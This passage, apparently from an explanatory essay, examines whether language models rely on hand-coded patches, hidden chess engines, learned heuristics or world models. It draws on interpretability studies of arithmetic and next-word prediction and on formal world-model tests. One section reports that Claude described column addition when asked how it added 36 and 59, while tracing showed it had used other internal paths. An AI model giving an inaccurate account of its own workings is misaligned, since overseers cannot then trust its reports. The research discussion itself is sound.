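| 2020 | 157 | 45% | 45% | 10% |
| 2022 | 80 | 50% | 40% | 10% |

The 2020 figures cover about 80 distinct prompts, most of them run at two settings. A difference of five percentage points is well within sampling noise for tests of this size. The newer answers were less bizarre and stayed on topic better, but some were worse. In 2020 GPT-3 correctly worked out that if six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, there are then seven, but in 2022 it answered five.

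These results make systematic patching hard to believe. Prominent critics had written the prompts, which had been public for almost two years, yet half the answers were still wrong or flawed.

Two of the prompts also bear directly on Smith's claim, because he had tried them in March and suspected that people had hand-coded the good answers. One asked what to do about a dining table too wide for a doorway. Smith got the answer to serve dinner in the dining room, and Davis and Marcus got the answer to turn the table sideways. The other asked why it was a bad idea to stir lemonade with a cigarette. Smith got the answer that it made the lemonade taste worse, and Davis and Marcus got the answer that ash got into it. All four answers are reasonable, and they don't look like copies of one stored text. When Davis and Marcus replaced the cigarette with a cookie, GPT-3's answer correctly had it disintegrate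 in the drink. When they used a napkin, it fell apart and got all over the speaker's shirt.

### Did OpenAI hide a chess engine in a language model?

In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a completion model, which continues a piece of text instead of taking turns in a chat. The programmer Grant Slatton soon reported that it played chess at an Elo rating of about 1800, better than roughly four in five players on the website Lichess. Another user had it play 150 games against the chess engine Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and found that 99.7% of its 8,000 moves were legal.

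Nicholas Carlini's *Playing chess with large language models* (2023) explains how to play against the model. The user supplies the game so far in standard notation, as a magazine would print it, and the model predicts the next move. Carlini connected the model to Lichess, lost to it, and saw it make at least a few thousand moves, none of them illegal. He thought it must be keeping track of the board in its activations. Mathieu Acher, in *Debunking the Chessboard*, set out to reproduce the rating. He found the results intriguing but disagreed with a tweet that presented them as a rebuttal to people who deny that language models reason or have world models.

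The suspicion grew in November 2024, when the blogger Dynomight played 13 language models against Stockfish on its lowest setting. *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, a forum post about the test, reports that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did far better than the others. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) reports that the others ranged down to a small Llama model. Newer OpenAI models did badly even though Dynomight gave them ten attempts at a legal move and, if all ten failed, chose one at random.

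It seemed odd that an older model played chess better than its successors. In a Hacker News thread started by crescit_eundo, also titled *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess*, one commenter suggested that OpenAI had special-cased chess for publicity and then not bothered to do so again. Another suspected that the model recognised a chess game and handed it to an engine. A commenter on dynomight's own site was willing to bet on cheating. The most concrete evidence anyone offered was a code contribution that added chess evaluations. These may show that somebody was interested in chess, but they only measure how well a model plays and don't supply any moves.

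Dynomight proposed four other explanations:

- Large models can play chess after pretraining, but training them to follow instructions ruins it.
- OpenAI trained this model on more chess games.
- Some transformer architectures suit chess better than others.
- Different types of training data compete with one another.

A week later Dynomight had a partial answer. In *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, Willison (2024) summarises Dynomight's finding that turning a chess game into a chat makes the model's moves much worse. With a lot of work on the prompts, Dynomight also got GPT-4o to play nearly as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. This removes much of the reason for suspicion, because if the newer model could also play, OpenAI need not have given the older one a secret chess engine.

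Carlini's tests from the previous year are more direct evidence, because the model made mistakes that a chess engine would be unlikely to make. He started a game with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White moves the king out on the second move. The model replied by moving its own king out, which is a terrible move but one that people often play as a joke. It also found the winning move in a very hard puzzle, then failed an easy one that only required pushing a pawn.

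Once, an opponent castled kingside, which is written "O-O", and the model output "-O". It was continuing the string of characters, which turned the opponent's move into "O-O-O", the notation for castling queenside. A program that passed positions to an engine would have treated "O-O" as a finished move and returned a reply to it.

Carlini also used a program to construct alternative games that reached the same positions through legal but absurd moves, with players throwing away their queens for no reason. The model did only half as well on puzzles after these games as it did after the real ones. An ordinary chess engine chooses its move from the position, so apart from details such as castling rights, the earlier moves don't affect its choice. Carlini suggests that the model may have inferred from the absurd moves that the players were weak and predicted weak moves to match, or that the strange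 sequence may have disrupted its internal representation of the board.

An engine set to play weakly could explain a missed puzzle, but it is much harder to explain why an engine would join in a joke opening, finish its opponent's move and play worse because of the game's history. OpenAI has not published the code that serves the model, so outsiders cannot completely rule out an engine, but Carlini's results make one very unlikely.

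Extra chess games in the training data are a far more plausible form of help. OpenAI researchers have reported that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games, limited to those of players rated 1800 or higher, and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct may have been trained on similar data. Small transformers trained only on chess games can learn to play without an engine.

### How to check for a patch

Rewording questions is more informative with a comparison group. A tester could write 100 questions of one kind, ask half of them, and keep the rest private until the company releases a new version. A patch would mainly improve answers to the questions the company had seen, while a better model should improve about equally on both halves. Smith had no private half, so he couldn't tell whether the company had patched the answers to his questions or improved the model generally.

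Resampling can provide evidence against a stored reply more easily than it can confirm one. A lookup table can't easily produce answers that vary in wording but agree in substance. Identical answers could come from a table or from a model that gives that answer a very high probability. Token probabilities, which OpenAI's web interface displayed for GPT-3, help distinguish the two. Repeating the comparison also requires a record of the model version and temperature.

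To tell mechanisms apart by their errors, the tester has to predict which mistakes each would make. For chess, one commenter proposed generating 1,000 random legal positions, unlike any in real games, and counting illegal moves. An engine would make none, while a language model might make many. The tester would first have to find a sequence of moves leading to each position, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays from game records.

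The strongest check is to run a model with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the parameters its developer has published. The tester can disconnect the computer from the internet, inspect the code that runs the model, and ask the same questions a month later knowing that nobody has changed the file. No contractor could rewrite an answer, and a hidden call to an online chess engine would fail. But a model that memorised the test answers during training will still give them offline, and developers often don't publish the training data that would show whether it contained those answers.

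## Heuristics found inside language models and watched forming in training

With open weights, researchers can rule out a hidden patch, and they can also disable parts of a network to see which answers change. If the developers saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model from known points in training, researchers can also find out when an ability appeared. The clearest results so far concern two modest abilities: predicting a word from the few words before it, and doing sums with small numbers.

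### Next-word prediction as counting

An n-gram is a sequence of n words or tokens, and the simplest language models just count them. Suppose "the tired dog" occurs 40 times in a collection of stories and "slept" comes next 12 times. An n-gram model then gives "slept" a probability of 12/40, or 0.3. For any context C and next token t,

p(t | C) = count(C followed by t) / count(C).

Long contexts rarely occur twice, so a counting model has to ignore part of the context. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) defines a family of rules for doing this. For each token in the context, a rule either keeps it, deletes it, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. Deleting "tired" from "the tired dog" means using the counts for "the dog". Replacing "tired" with a wildcard pools the counts for "the brown dog", "the furry dog" and every other phrase of the form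 "the * dog". Contexts of up to seven tokens allow 378 rules.

Nguyen trained a transformer, the type of network behind GPT models, on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4. The network had 160 million parameters. For each context, he found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the network's, then checked whether the rule and the network had the same top prediction. They agreed in 79% of cases, and in 68% in a similar experiment on Wikipedia.

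Some of the matches behind these figures will be luck, because Nguyen picked the rule for each context from hundreds of options after seeing the network's prediction. He calls the result a description rather than an explanation, because an explanation would require knowing in advance which rule the network will follow and why.

His result from repeated training runs is harder to attribute to chance. He trained five networks on the same stories in different orders. When the five networks agreed on a prediction, some rule usually described it well, even if the context was rare in the stories.

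During training, the network's predictions first came to resemble rules with short contexts, then moved away from those towards rules with longer ones. Nguyen also trained a larger network for ten passes through the stories, long enough for it to overfit, improving on its training text while getting worse on new text. When he showed this network only the last few tokens of a passage, its predictions eventually got worse even on the stories it had trained on. He concludes that it was memorising long passages and losing its more general use of short contexts.

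### The same phases in different architectures

Transformers might learn short sequences first because of some peculiarity in their architecture. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) tested this in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, using 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Some models were transformers, and others used Mamba or RWKV, two quite different architectures. To compare the three directly, they also trained small models of each kind on the same text in the same order.

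They then tried to predict the probability that each model gave to a word from three simple quantities:

log p(word) ≈ b₀ + b₁ · log(frequency) + b₂ · log(5-gram probability) + b₃ · similarity.

Frequency is how common the word is overall, and the 5-gram probability comes from counts of what followed the previous four words. Similarity is how close the word's meaning is to the meanings of the words before it. Language models respond to this similarity. When Misra and colleagues, whom Michaelov's group cites, put the word "airplane" in front of "I want to become a …", BERT gave "pilot" a higher probability. None of the sentences used to test the three-part formula appeared in the models' training data.

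Every model went through the same phases. At first the weights on frequency and similarity rose sharply, while the 5-gram weight stayed near zero. Then the frequency weight fell and the 5-gram weight rose. Finally the weights settled.

At the end of the first phase, the three heuristics explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in the models' predictions, depending on the model. The 98% figure describes a model early in its training, when it has learned little beyond which words are common. The fit then got worse, most of all in the largest models, though it never fell below 50%. During this later period, the largest models also began to beat smaller ones on standard benchmarks. Michaelov and colleagues think these models' predictions had come to reflect more complex cues.

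A good fit doesn't show that a model uses these heuristics, because a model with a detailed representation of a kitchen would also give high probabilities to common words and words about cooking. Two studies that Michaelov's group cites provide more direct evidence. Voita and colleagues found neurons that seem to respond only to particular n-grams, with more of them in larger models. Chang and Bergen found circuits in the Pythia models that predict a word from the one before it.

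The comparison of architectures is more relevant to where the heuristics come from. After 80 training steps, the predictions of the three kinds of model correlated at 0.93 or higher. Engineers had written different code for each kind, but all three trained on the same text and the same task. Michaelov's group suggests that predicting the next word may be the decisive influence on these phases.

### From a prediction back to the training text

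A researcher can look up every passage that contributed to an n-gram rule's counts, which is a modest way of tracing an ability to training documents. Nguyen did this for about 6,000 seven-token contexts. The more often a context occurred in the stories, the closer the network's prediction came to the counts of what followed it, though with a lot of scatter. Among contexts that occurred only once, some predictions closely matched the token that had followed, while others gave it almost no probability. He also cites several studies in which models did better on tasks when the relevant material was more common in their training data.

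Michaelov's group found that counts from a different text collection explained a model's predictions about as well as counts from the collection it had trained on. This limits how far such heuristics can be traced to training data, because they seem to reflect regularities that any large body of English text would contain and may not come from particular documents.

A rarer ability may well come from particular documents, but a correlation between how often a topic appears in the training data and how well the model handles it can't identify them, because common topics may also be easier. To identify them, researchers would have to retrain the model without the suspected documents, as Ngo and colleagues did.

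### Sums in four open models

Arithmetic allows a sharper test than word prediction because the alternatives are clear. A network could learn a general procedure, such as the column addition children learn, or it could memorise the answer to each sum, of which there are 90,601 with both numbers between 0 and 300. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found a mechanism somewhere between the two in four open models: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The models received no extra arithmetic training for the study.

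They started by finding out which parts of a network matter. They gave it a problem such as "226 − 68 =", and replaced the activations of one component with those it had produced for a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If 158 then became less probable and 38 more probable, the component was important. A set of important components is called a circuit. To check that they had found enough of it, the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations and calculated

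F = (S(circuit) − S(nothing)) / (S(whole model) − S(nothing)),

where S is the score the network gives to the right answer divided by the highest score it gives to any token. F was 0.96 on average in Llama3-8B, so the circuit accounted for nearly all of the model's performance on these problems.

Llama3-8B does arithmetic roughly as follows. Neurons in the first layer add information about each number. One fires for numbers near 17 or 170, another for numbers above 100, and another for numbers that end in 8. Three attention heads, components that move information between tokens, then copy the two numbers and the operator to the equals sign. From the middle layers onwards, neurons at that position build up the answer. A probe could read the correct answer from the activations in these layers, but not from those in earlier layers.

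Each of these later neurons makes a small contribution, and the contributions add up:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here a is how strongly a neuron fires, and v is a fixed list of numbers. In many neurons, v directly raises the scores of particular answers. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for correct arithmetic. Most of them fired on patterns that a person can recognise, which the researchers sorted into five types.

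| Type of heuristic | Example of when a neuron fires | Does the example apply to 226 − 68? |
|---|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 | Yes |
| Remainder | The first number is even | Yes |
| Digit pattern | A number has 1 in the hundreds place and 2 in the units place | No |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same, which in subtraction raises the score of 0 | No |
| Several results | The result of a division is 4, 5 or 7 | No |

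A few such heuristics can together pick out one answer without a general procedure. Suppose that one neuron raises the scores of all results from 150 to 180, another raises those of results that end in 8, and a third raises those of results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two neurons both raise the scores of 158, 168 and 178. Of these, only 158 leaves a remainder of 2, so it gets the highest score. In the real network, many more neurons contribute, and none determines the answer alone.

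A computer program sorted 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator into at least one type. The criterion was fairly loose, since a neuron matched a type if at least 60% of the problems it responded to most strongly fitted the pattern. Nikankin and colleagues had chosen the types themselves after looking at plots of the neurons, and they acknowledge that people tend to impose their own categories on a network.

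### Disabling the heuristics

The interventions make the case much stronger because they tested whether the network uses these neurons as the categories imply. The researchers switched off all the neurons of one kind, such as those for an even first number, then tested the network on 100 problems that fitted the pattern and 100 that didn't, all of which it had previously got right. Accuracy on the problems that fitted dropped by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and by less on the others. The network could still solve many of the problems that fitted because other heuristics also contributed to the right answer.

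In a second experiment, the researchers took a single problem and used its numbers and answer to list the heuristics that should apply to it. Switching off the neurons for those heuristics lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for heuristics that didn't apply. The classification had correctly predicted which neurons a particular sum depends on, which would be unlikely if the researchers had only imagined the types.

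The study is less successful at explaining mistakes. Problems that Llama3-8B got wrong had more applicable heuristics on average than problems it got right, the opposite of what one would expect if mistakes happened because too few heuristics applied. The only difference in the expected direction was that the combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker on the problems it got wrong. That difference is between the averages of two groups of 50 problems, and it doesn't explain why the model gets a given sum wrong.

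### Watching the heuristics form

Pythia's developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, so Nikankin's group could track how the arithmetic neurons changed. They started at step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint at which Pythia-6.9B did arithmetic well, and looked again every 10,000 steps until training ended at step 143,000.

The final set of heuristics formed gradually. At each checkpoint, some neurons already had the role they would have at the end of training, and their share grew. On average, these neurons accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution at a given checkpoint. The others gradually became unimportant. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so there was no sign that the model had first used another method and later replaced it.

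Some small networks do replace one method with another. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then rather suddenly starts to solve new ones. Other researchers have found that some small networks trained only on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) end up with a proper algorithm. Nikankin's group saw nothing like this in Pythia, but their analysis starts at step 23,000, when the model could already add, so it can't show what happened earlier.

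Engineers may have encouraged these heuristics unintentionally. Llama 3's tokenizer encodes each whole number up to 1,000 as a single token, so the network doesn't receive the separate digits that column addition requires. Nikankin's group warns that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced the same kind of calculation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. Networks often store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement called superposition, so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate Claude's layers of neurons, using a larger number of features that are easier to interpret, with only a few active at once. The imitation had a reconstruction error of about 22%, so they treated what they saw in it as hypotheses and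 checked important ones by intervening on Claude itself.

For the prompt "36+59=", they found two paths running in parallel.

1. The first path works with approximate sizes. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and this activates a feature for sums near 92.
2. The second path works with last digits. One feature responds because the second number ends in 9, and another responds to the combination of a 6 and a 9. This second feature acts like an entry in a memorised addition table, and it activates a feature for sums that end in 5.

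The answer then has to be near 92 and end in 5. The candidates are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest. No step corresponds to carrying the 1, because the approximate path already supplies the tens. If this account is right, the rough estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum. With an estimate of 89, for example, 85 would be closer than 95 and Claude would get the sum wrong.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, as schools teach. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found that Claude had still used the same two paths as before. It had learned to explain addition from the many explanations of column addition in its training text. Its way of adding came from adjustments to its parameters, which no text describes. A model's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence of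 what it does.

The table-entry feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text where the sum isn't written out. It was active in a list of astronomical observations, where a measurement had begun at minute 6 and the earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the next number was likely to be 45. It was also active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and Claude predicted 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

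This suggests that a simple heuristic can have broad use. The feature is a lookup with no information about journals or telescopes, but Claude uses it wherever such an addition helps, much as a programmer reuses a subroutine. In "(4 + 5) * 3", Claude also used the sum as an intermediate step to reach the correct answer, 27.

### Heuristics or an algorithm?

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied addition at about the same time and described a method closer to an algorithm. They found that models represent numbers partly as positions on circles. On a circle with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, so 6 sits at 216 degrees and 9 at 324. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 6 + 9. The model can combine several such circles with a representation of the number's size to find the sum.

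This is another way to get the last digit, and Anthropic's researchers think the features they found largely show the same method, though some don't fit it, such as one for sums that begin with 95. Nikankin's group likewise considers earlier work on circular representations correct but incomplete. So part of the disagreement is about the level of description, because researchers see many separate heuristics when they look at individual neurons and a more unified procedure when they look at how the network represents numbers.

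Testing a model on longer numbers is one way to tell whether it has learned a procedure for addition or a collection of heuristics. A child who can carry can add numbers of any length, given enough paper, but heuristics for three-digit results don't cover six-digit ones. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (2026) describes a small Llama model that researchers trained further on arithmetic. They could read the last digit of each number from the model's activations, but could hardly read the last digit of the sum. Even with a better internal representation of the numbers, accuracy still collapsed on numbers with more digits. The paper cautions that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent them and whether it can apply the procedure, so a failure doesn't show which of the two went wrong.

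*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) extends this approach beyond sums. It explains that models compare measurements using some heuristics tied to the numbers and others tied to the units.

### Is a bag of heuristics all there is?

Some researchers who study the inside of networks have generalised from such cases. The strong form of their hypothesis is that everything a language model does, including behaviour that looks like planning or reasoning, comes from a "bag of heuristics". They define a heuristic as a simple, local function that people can understand and that the network learned from its training data, such as a lookup, a logical test or a bit of arithmetic. They think each layer contains many of these, and later layers work on the results of earlier ones. They point to the Othello network as another example.

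Critics object that this definition excludes almost nothing, because any computation can be broken down into simple local functions. A chess engine searches through future positions, yet it runs on logic gates that each do something trivial. A network with a detailed world model would also count as a bag of heuristics, because its world model would consist of small functions too. One critic suggested limits that would let the hypothesis rule something out, such as requiring that each heuristic depend on fewer than five others or pass on no more than 30 bits of information.

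The hypothesis's main advocate concedes that it is compatible with almost any behaviour by a future model, but he would rather collect more examples than set its limits now. He thinks its testable claim is that people will be able to understand a model once they have divided it into heuristics. The critic answers that this doesn't follow either, since anyone can understand a logic gate but hardly anyone can understand a processor by studying its gates. The advocate replies that researchers could use automated tools and would seldom need to understand many heuristics at once.

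The reply may well be a good reason to look for heuristics, but it replaces a claim about what models contain with one about what people can understand. It also no longer supports the conclusion many readers would draw from the hypothesis, that models have no world models.

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 13 turns "stay" into "fgnl". GPT-4 did unusually well on a shift of 13, by far the most common in online text, which suggests memorisation. But it also did better on short shifts than on long ones, as one would expect if it were counting through the alphabet and sometimes making mistakes. McCoy's group calls this noisy reasoning. The advocate of heuristics suggests instead that GPT-4 has a heuristic for moving a letter by one place and can chain it only a limited number of times. These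 may not be different explanations, but the second does predict something specific that researchers could look for, a set of components that turn a into b, b into c, and so on.

The evidence is also biased toward simple heuristics. They are easier to find than complicated structures, so researchers will find more of them even in a model that has plenty of both.

### Where the heuristics came from, and what else a model may contain

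The Pythia results leave little doubt that the model learned its arithmetic heuristics in training. Pythia's code contains nothing about remainders or about results between 150 and 180. Only training changed the parameters between checkpoints, and the arithmetic neurons developed their final roles over those steps. Switching those neurons off removed the model's ability to do arithmetic, so the answers weren't coming from a calculator elsewhere in the system. Beckmann and Queloz say that features in general emerge from training and are not explicitly programmed.

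Anthropic similarly writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that Claude learns its own strategies during training, and that they "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". The tracing supports this less directly than the checkpoints do for Pythia, because Anthropic examined one finished model. That model had also gone through post-training, so the results can't show at which stage the two paths for addition appeared.

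Studying arithmetic reveals much less about world models, mainly because a sum has so little state. In a board game or a city, a model has to keep track of a situation that changes with every move, whereas the numbers and operator in "36 + 59" don't change. A network could add entirely by heuristics and still track the position in a chess game. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the same model contains both simple heuristics and more sophisticated mechanisms, and that we should ask which mechanism performs a given task rather than how sophisticated language models are in general.

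Anthropic's researchers found a possible case of the more sophisticated kind when they gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a medical problem. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Claude had to name one other symptom to ask about, and it suggested visual disturbances, which are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, but features for it were active inside the network. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude suggested asking about a decreased appetite instead, which would fit a disease of the bile ducts or gallbladder.

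Claude had represented an unstated fact about the patient and used it to choose a question. That is part of what Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require of a world model, though a single diagnosis represents only a small part of what matters about a patient. The same researchers found that Claude also used many heuristics in cases like this, some of them medically doubtful. In another case, a woman had developed a sudden severe headache at the gym. Claude's features for a brain haemorrhage were active, which was reasonable, but its features for meningitis were also active, even though meningitis was an unlikely diagnosis.

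## Formal tests for a world model

Whether Claude's preeclampsia features belong to a world model depends on how strictly one defines the term. Some researchers define it by conditions on a network's activations. Others test which continuations a model accepts after different inputs, and a few have proved theorems about what a capable agent must have learned. A system can meet one of these standards and fail another, so the claim that it "has a world model" is not very informative by itself.

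### Reading the world from the activations

Li and colleagues begin with a world W, which can be as small as a board game. A network receives only an observation of it, such as a photograph or a text. They write α for the process that turns a state of the world, w, into an input, and f for everything the network does with that input. Because a network works in layers, one can cut the computation after any layer and write

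f = f₂ ∘ f₁,

which means "do f₁, then f₂". The function f₁ produces the activations at the cut, and f₂ turns those activations into the output.

The activations contain a world model if there are two simple functions, g and φ, such that

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

for every state w. Here φ gives a simplified description of the world, and g is a probe that recovers the description from the activations. In one of their examples, a network steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The state w is a real living room, α is the camera, and φ(w) is the robot's position on a floor plan. The network has a floor-plan model if the probe gets the position right wherever the robot goes. Real networks are imprecise, so a good approximation is enough.

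Without the word "simple", the definition would be empty, because one could pick any g, define φ as whatever g produces, and conclude that the network has a model of that. Researchers therefore fix the permitted functions in advance. For g, they usually allow only linear functions, which are weighted sums of activations, or the value of a single neuron. They often can't write a formula for φ, so they accept a description that a person could quickly supply.

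### The sentiment neuron, term by term

The network trained on Amazon reviews, which Radford and colleagues built in 2017, fits the definition like this:

| Term | In the review network |
|---|---|
| World W | Reviewers, including how they feel about a product |
| Observation α | People write reviews and somebody collects them |
| Input | The text of a review so far |
| Activations | The values of the network's neurons |
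| Description φ | A person labels the reviewer's sentiment |
| Probe g | Read one particular neuron |
| Output | The next character |

A network can meet the definition for uninteresting reasons, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude such cases. They call a world model *learned* if no equally simple function computes it directly from the input, that is, if no simple r satisfies r(x) = g(f₁(x)) for every input x. The sentiment probe reads one neuron, so a comparable function of the input would read one character, which doesn't reveal whether the reviewer liked the product. But the result depends on which functions one allows, since a weighted count of words such as "excellent" and "refund" would predict sentiment fairly well.

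This sense of "learned" is narrower than the usual one. A representation can fail the condition even though training alone produced it, because the condition concerns what the network adds to its input, not whether engineers wrote anything.

A network's inputs can implicitly contain quantities that it is never given directly. Suppose a network receives only the successive positions of a swinging pendulum, and a probe finds the pendulum's speed in its activations. This result is unremarkable, because subtracting one position from the next gives the speed. Floris Takens proved more generally that, for a smooth system with n variables, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are usually enough to reconstruct the whole state, up to a smooth distortion.

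A world model is *emergent* if no equally simple function reads it from the output, so there is no simple s such that s(f₂(z)) = g(z) for activations z. If Radford's group had trained the network to label sentiment, nobody would be surprised to find sentiment inside it. They trained it to predict characters, and the probability of an "e" says almost nothing about the reviewer's mood. (Many people use "emergent" for abilities that appear suddenly during training, which is a different idea.)

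Even a learned, emergent model may do nothing, because f₂ may ignore it. To call a model *causal*, Li's group requires it to determine some aspect of the output. If h extracts that aspect, then

h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z))

for some function φ₂, and the aspect must vary from case to case. For the review network, h is a person's judgement of whether the continuation is positive. Setting the neuron to zero or one changed that judgement in the predicted direction. A model is causally *complete* if it fixes the entire output, which the sentiment neuron doesn't, since a happy reviewer's next letter could be almost anything. Li and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a complete world model inside ChatGPT, but they think it may be possible for networks trained on small artificial tasks. They also mention one later study that questioned the neuron's role in prediction, and judge its results unclear.

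The causal condition helps with a puzzle that Melanie Mitchell raises in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. A map is useful only to somebody who can read it, so the puzzle is what reads a map inside a network. In the factorised picture, the remaining layers, f₂, are supposed to read it, and an intervention tests whether they do.

Finally, a model is *local* if the equations hold only for some subset of the world's states. The sentiment neuron, for example, may be useless on a legal contract. Li's group suspects that local models are the most one can hope to find in general-purpose systems, and cites as an example experiments described in *Language Models as World Models* (Andreas, 2024). Language models from around 2019 read instructions for pouring coloured liquids between beakers, and a linear probe recovered the exact state of about 75% of the beakers, compared with 63% for assuming that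 nothing had changed since the start. Another group then showed that tracking only whether each beaker had been emptied was enough to get most of the probe's accuracy. Models could still do a harder version of the task, but apparently only if their pretraining had included code.

### A map of the world in word counts

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found that language models represent geography linearly. A weighted sum of the activations for a place name estimates where the place is. Many people took this as a sign that the models had built a picture of the Earth from text.

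Li's group objects that the text may already contain the map in a form almost as easy to read as the one in the network's activations. Suppose a collection of travel writing mentions Lyon together with Marseille 900 times and with Warsaw 40 times, while Kraków appears with Warsaw 800 times and with Marseille 30. These counts roughly indicate the distances between the cities. Standard methods for compressing a table of such counts into a few dimensions will tend to put neighbouring cities close together. Andreas says people have decoded map-like structures even from the results of methods like these that predate neural language models. If a network's input consisted of such counts, a map in its activations would not meet the condition for being learned.

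A table with a column for every word in the language has so many dimensions that some weighted sum of its columns will fit almost any set of locations, including random ones, so a good fit alone is weak evidence. Li and colleagues find the linear structure interesting because it remains when researchers keep only the few dimensions in which the counts vary most.

The objection also doesn't fully apply to a language model, which receives a prompt and no table of counts. The word "Lyon" alone contains no information about Marseille. The network had to accumulate that information during training, so it learned the map in the ordinary sense. It is still unclear whether it did more than accumulate counts. One could test this by fitting the same kind of probe to the network's activations and to compressed counts from its training text, then comparing how well each probe places cities that weren't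 used to fit either one. Li's group says only that more work would be needed to show that the map is learned in their sense.

### Judging a model by its continuations

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) propose a test that needs no access to activations. They assume the world is a deterministic finite automaton, which is a finite list of states with rules for which moves are valid in each state and where each move leads. Many board games and street maps fit this description.

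The test rests on the Myhill-Nerode theorem, a classic result about formal languages. Call two sequences of moves s₁ and s₂ equivalent if, for every continuation x,

s₁x is valid if and only if s₂x is valid.

According to the theorem, the smallest automaton for a domain has exactly one state for each group of equivalent sequences. Each state is therefore fully defined by the continuations that can follow it. A model with the right states accepts the same continuations after any two sequences that reach the same state. When two sequences reach different states, the model accepts at least one continuation after one sequence that it rejects after the other.

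A simpler test is to check whether the model's next moves are valid. Vafa's group proves that a model has recovered the automaton if, after every valid sequence, it accepts exactly the right set of next moves. But a nearly perfect score is much weaker evidence than a perfect one. In their example, a version of Connect 4, players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that gives every column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board. Yet if the columns are 1,000 discs high, its next move is valid in more than 99% of states, because hardly any state has a full column.

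Longer continuations expose such a program. For a pair of sequences, Vafa and colleagues collect the shortest continuations that are valid after s₁ but not after s₂, which they call the boundary. They do the same for the continuations that the model accepts, and compute two numbers:

- Recall is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after s₁ and rejects after s₂.
- Precision is the share of the model's own boundary that really is valid only after s₁.

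The distinction score averages these over pairs of sequences that reach different states. The compression score uses pairs that reach the same state. The same continuations are valid after both sequences in such a pair, so the model gets 1 if it accepts the same continuations after both and 0 otherwise. A language model gives some probability to every token, so the researchers set a threshold for acceptance, usually 1%. A very low threshold makes a model accept nearly everything, which raises its compression score and can lower its recall.

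### Four rooms in a row

A corridor with four rooms, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, shows how the scores work. A walker starts in room 1 and moves left (L) or right (R). Rooms 2 and 3 allow the same next moves, so it takes two moves to distinguish them. RR is possible from room 2 but not room 3, and LL is possible from room 3 but not room 2.

Suppose a program has one heuristic, which is to reject a fourth consecutive L or R and accept everything else. Nobody can take four steps in the same direction in a corridor of four rooms, so the program never rejects a valid move. All its next moves from the middle rooms are also correct.

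| Moves so far | Room | Is RR valid? | Program on RR | Is LL valid? | Program on LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | Yes | Accepts | No | Accepts |
| RRL | 2 | Yes | Accepts | No | Accepts |
| RR | 3 | No | Rejects | Yes | Accepts |
| RRLR | 3 | No | Accepts | Yes | Accepts |

The distinction test compares the prefixes R and RR, using continuations of up to two moves. The program correctly accepts the continuation RR after the prefix R and rejects it after the prefix RR, so its recall in that direction is 1. In the other direction, it should accept LL only after RR, but it accepts LL after both prefixes, so its recall is 0.

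RR and RRLR both end in room 3, but the program accepts a further RR only after RRLR, because the L has interrupted the run. It therefore scores 0 for compression on this pair. It scores 1 on R and RRL, which both end in room 2. It is wrong about LL after both, but compression measures only whether its answers match. With three-move continuations it fails this pair too, because it rejects RRR after R and accepts it after RRL.

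A program that accepts every move in every situation would get a perfect compression score and zero recall, so neither score is informative alone.

### Seating puzzles

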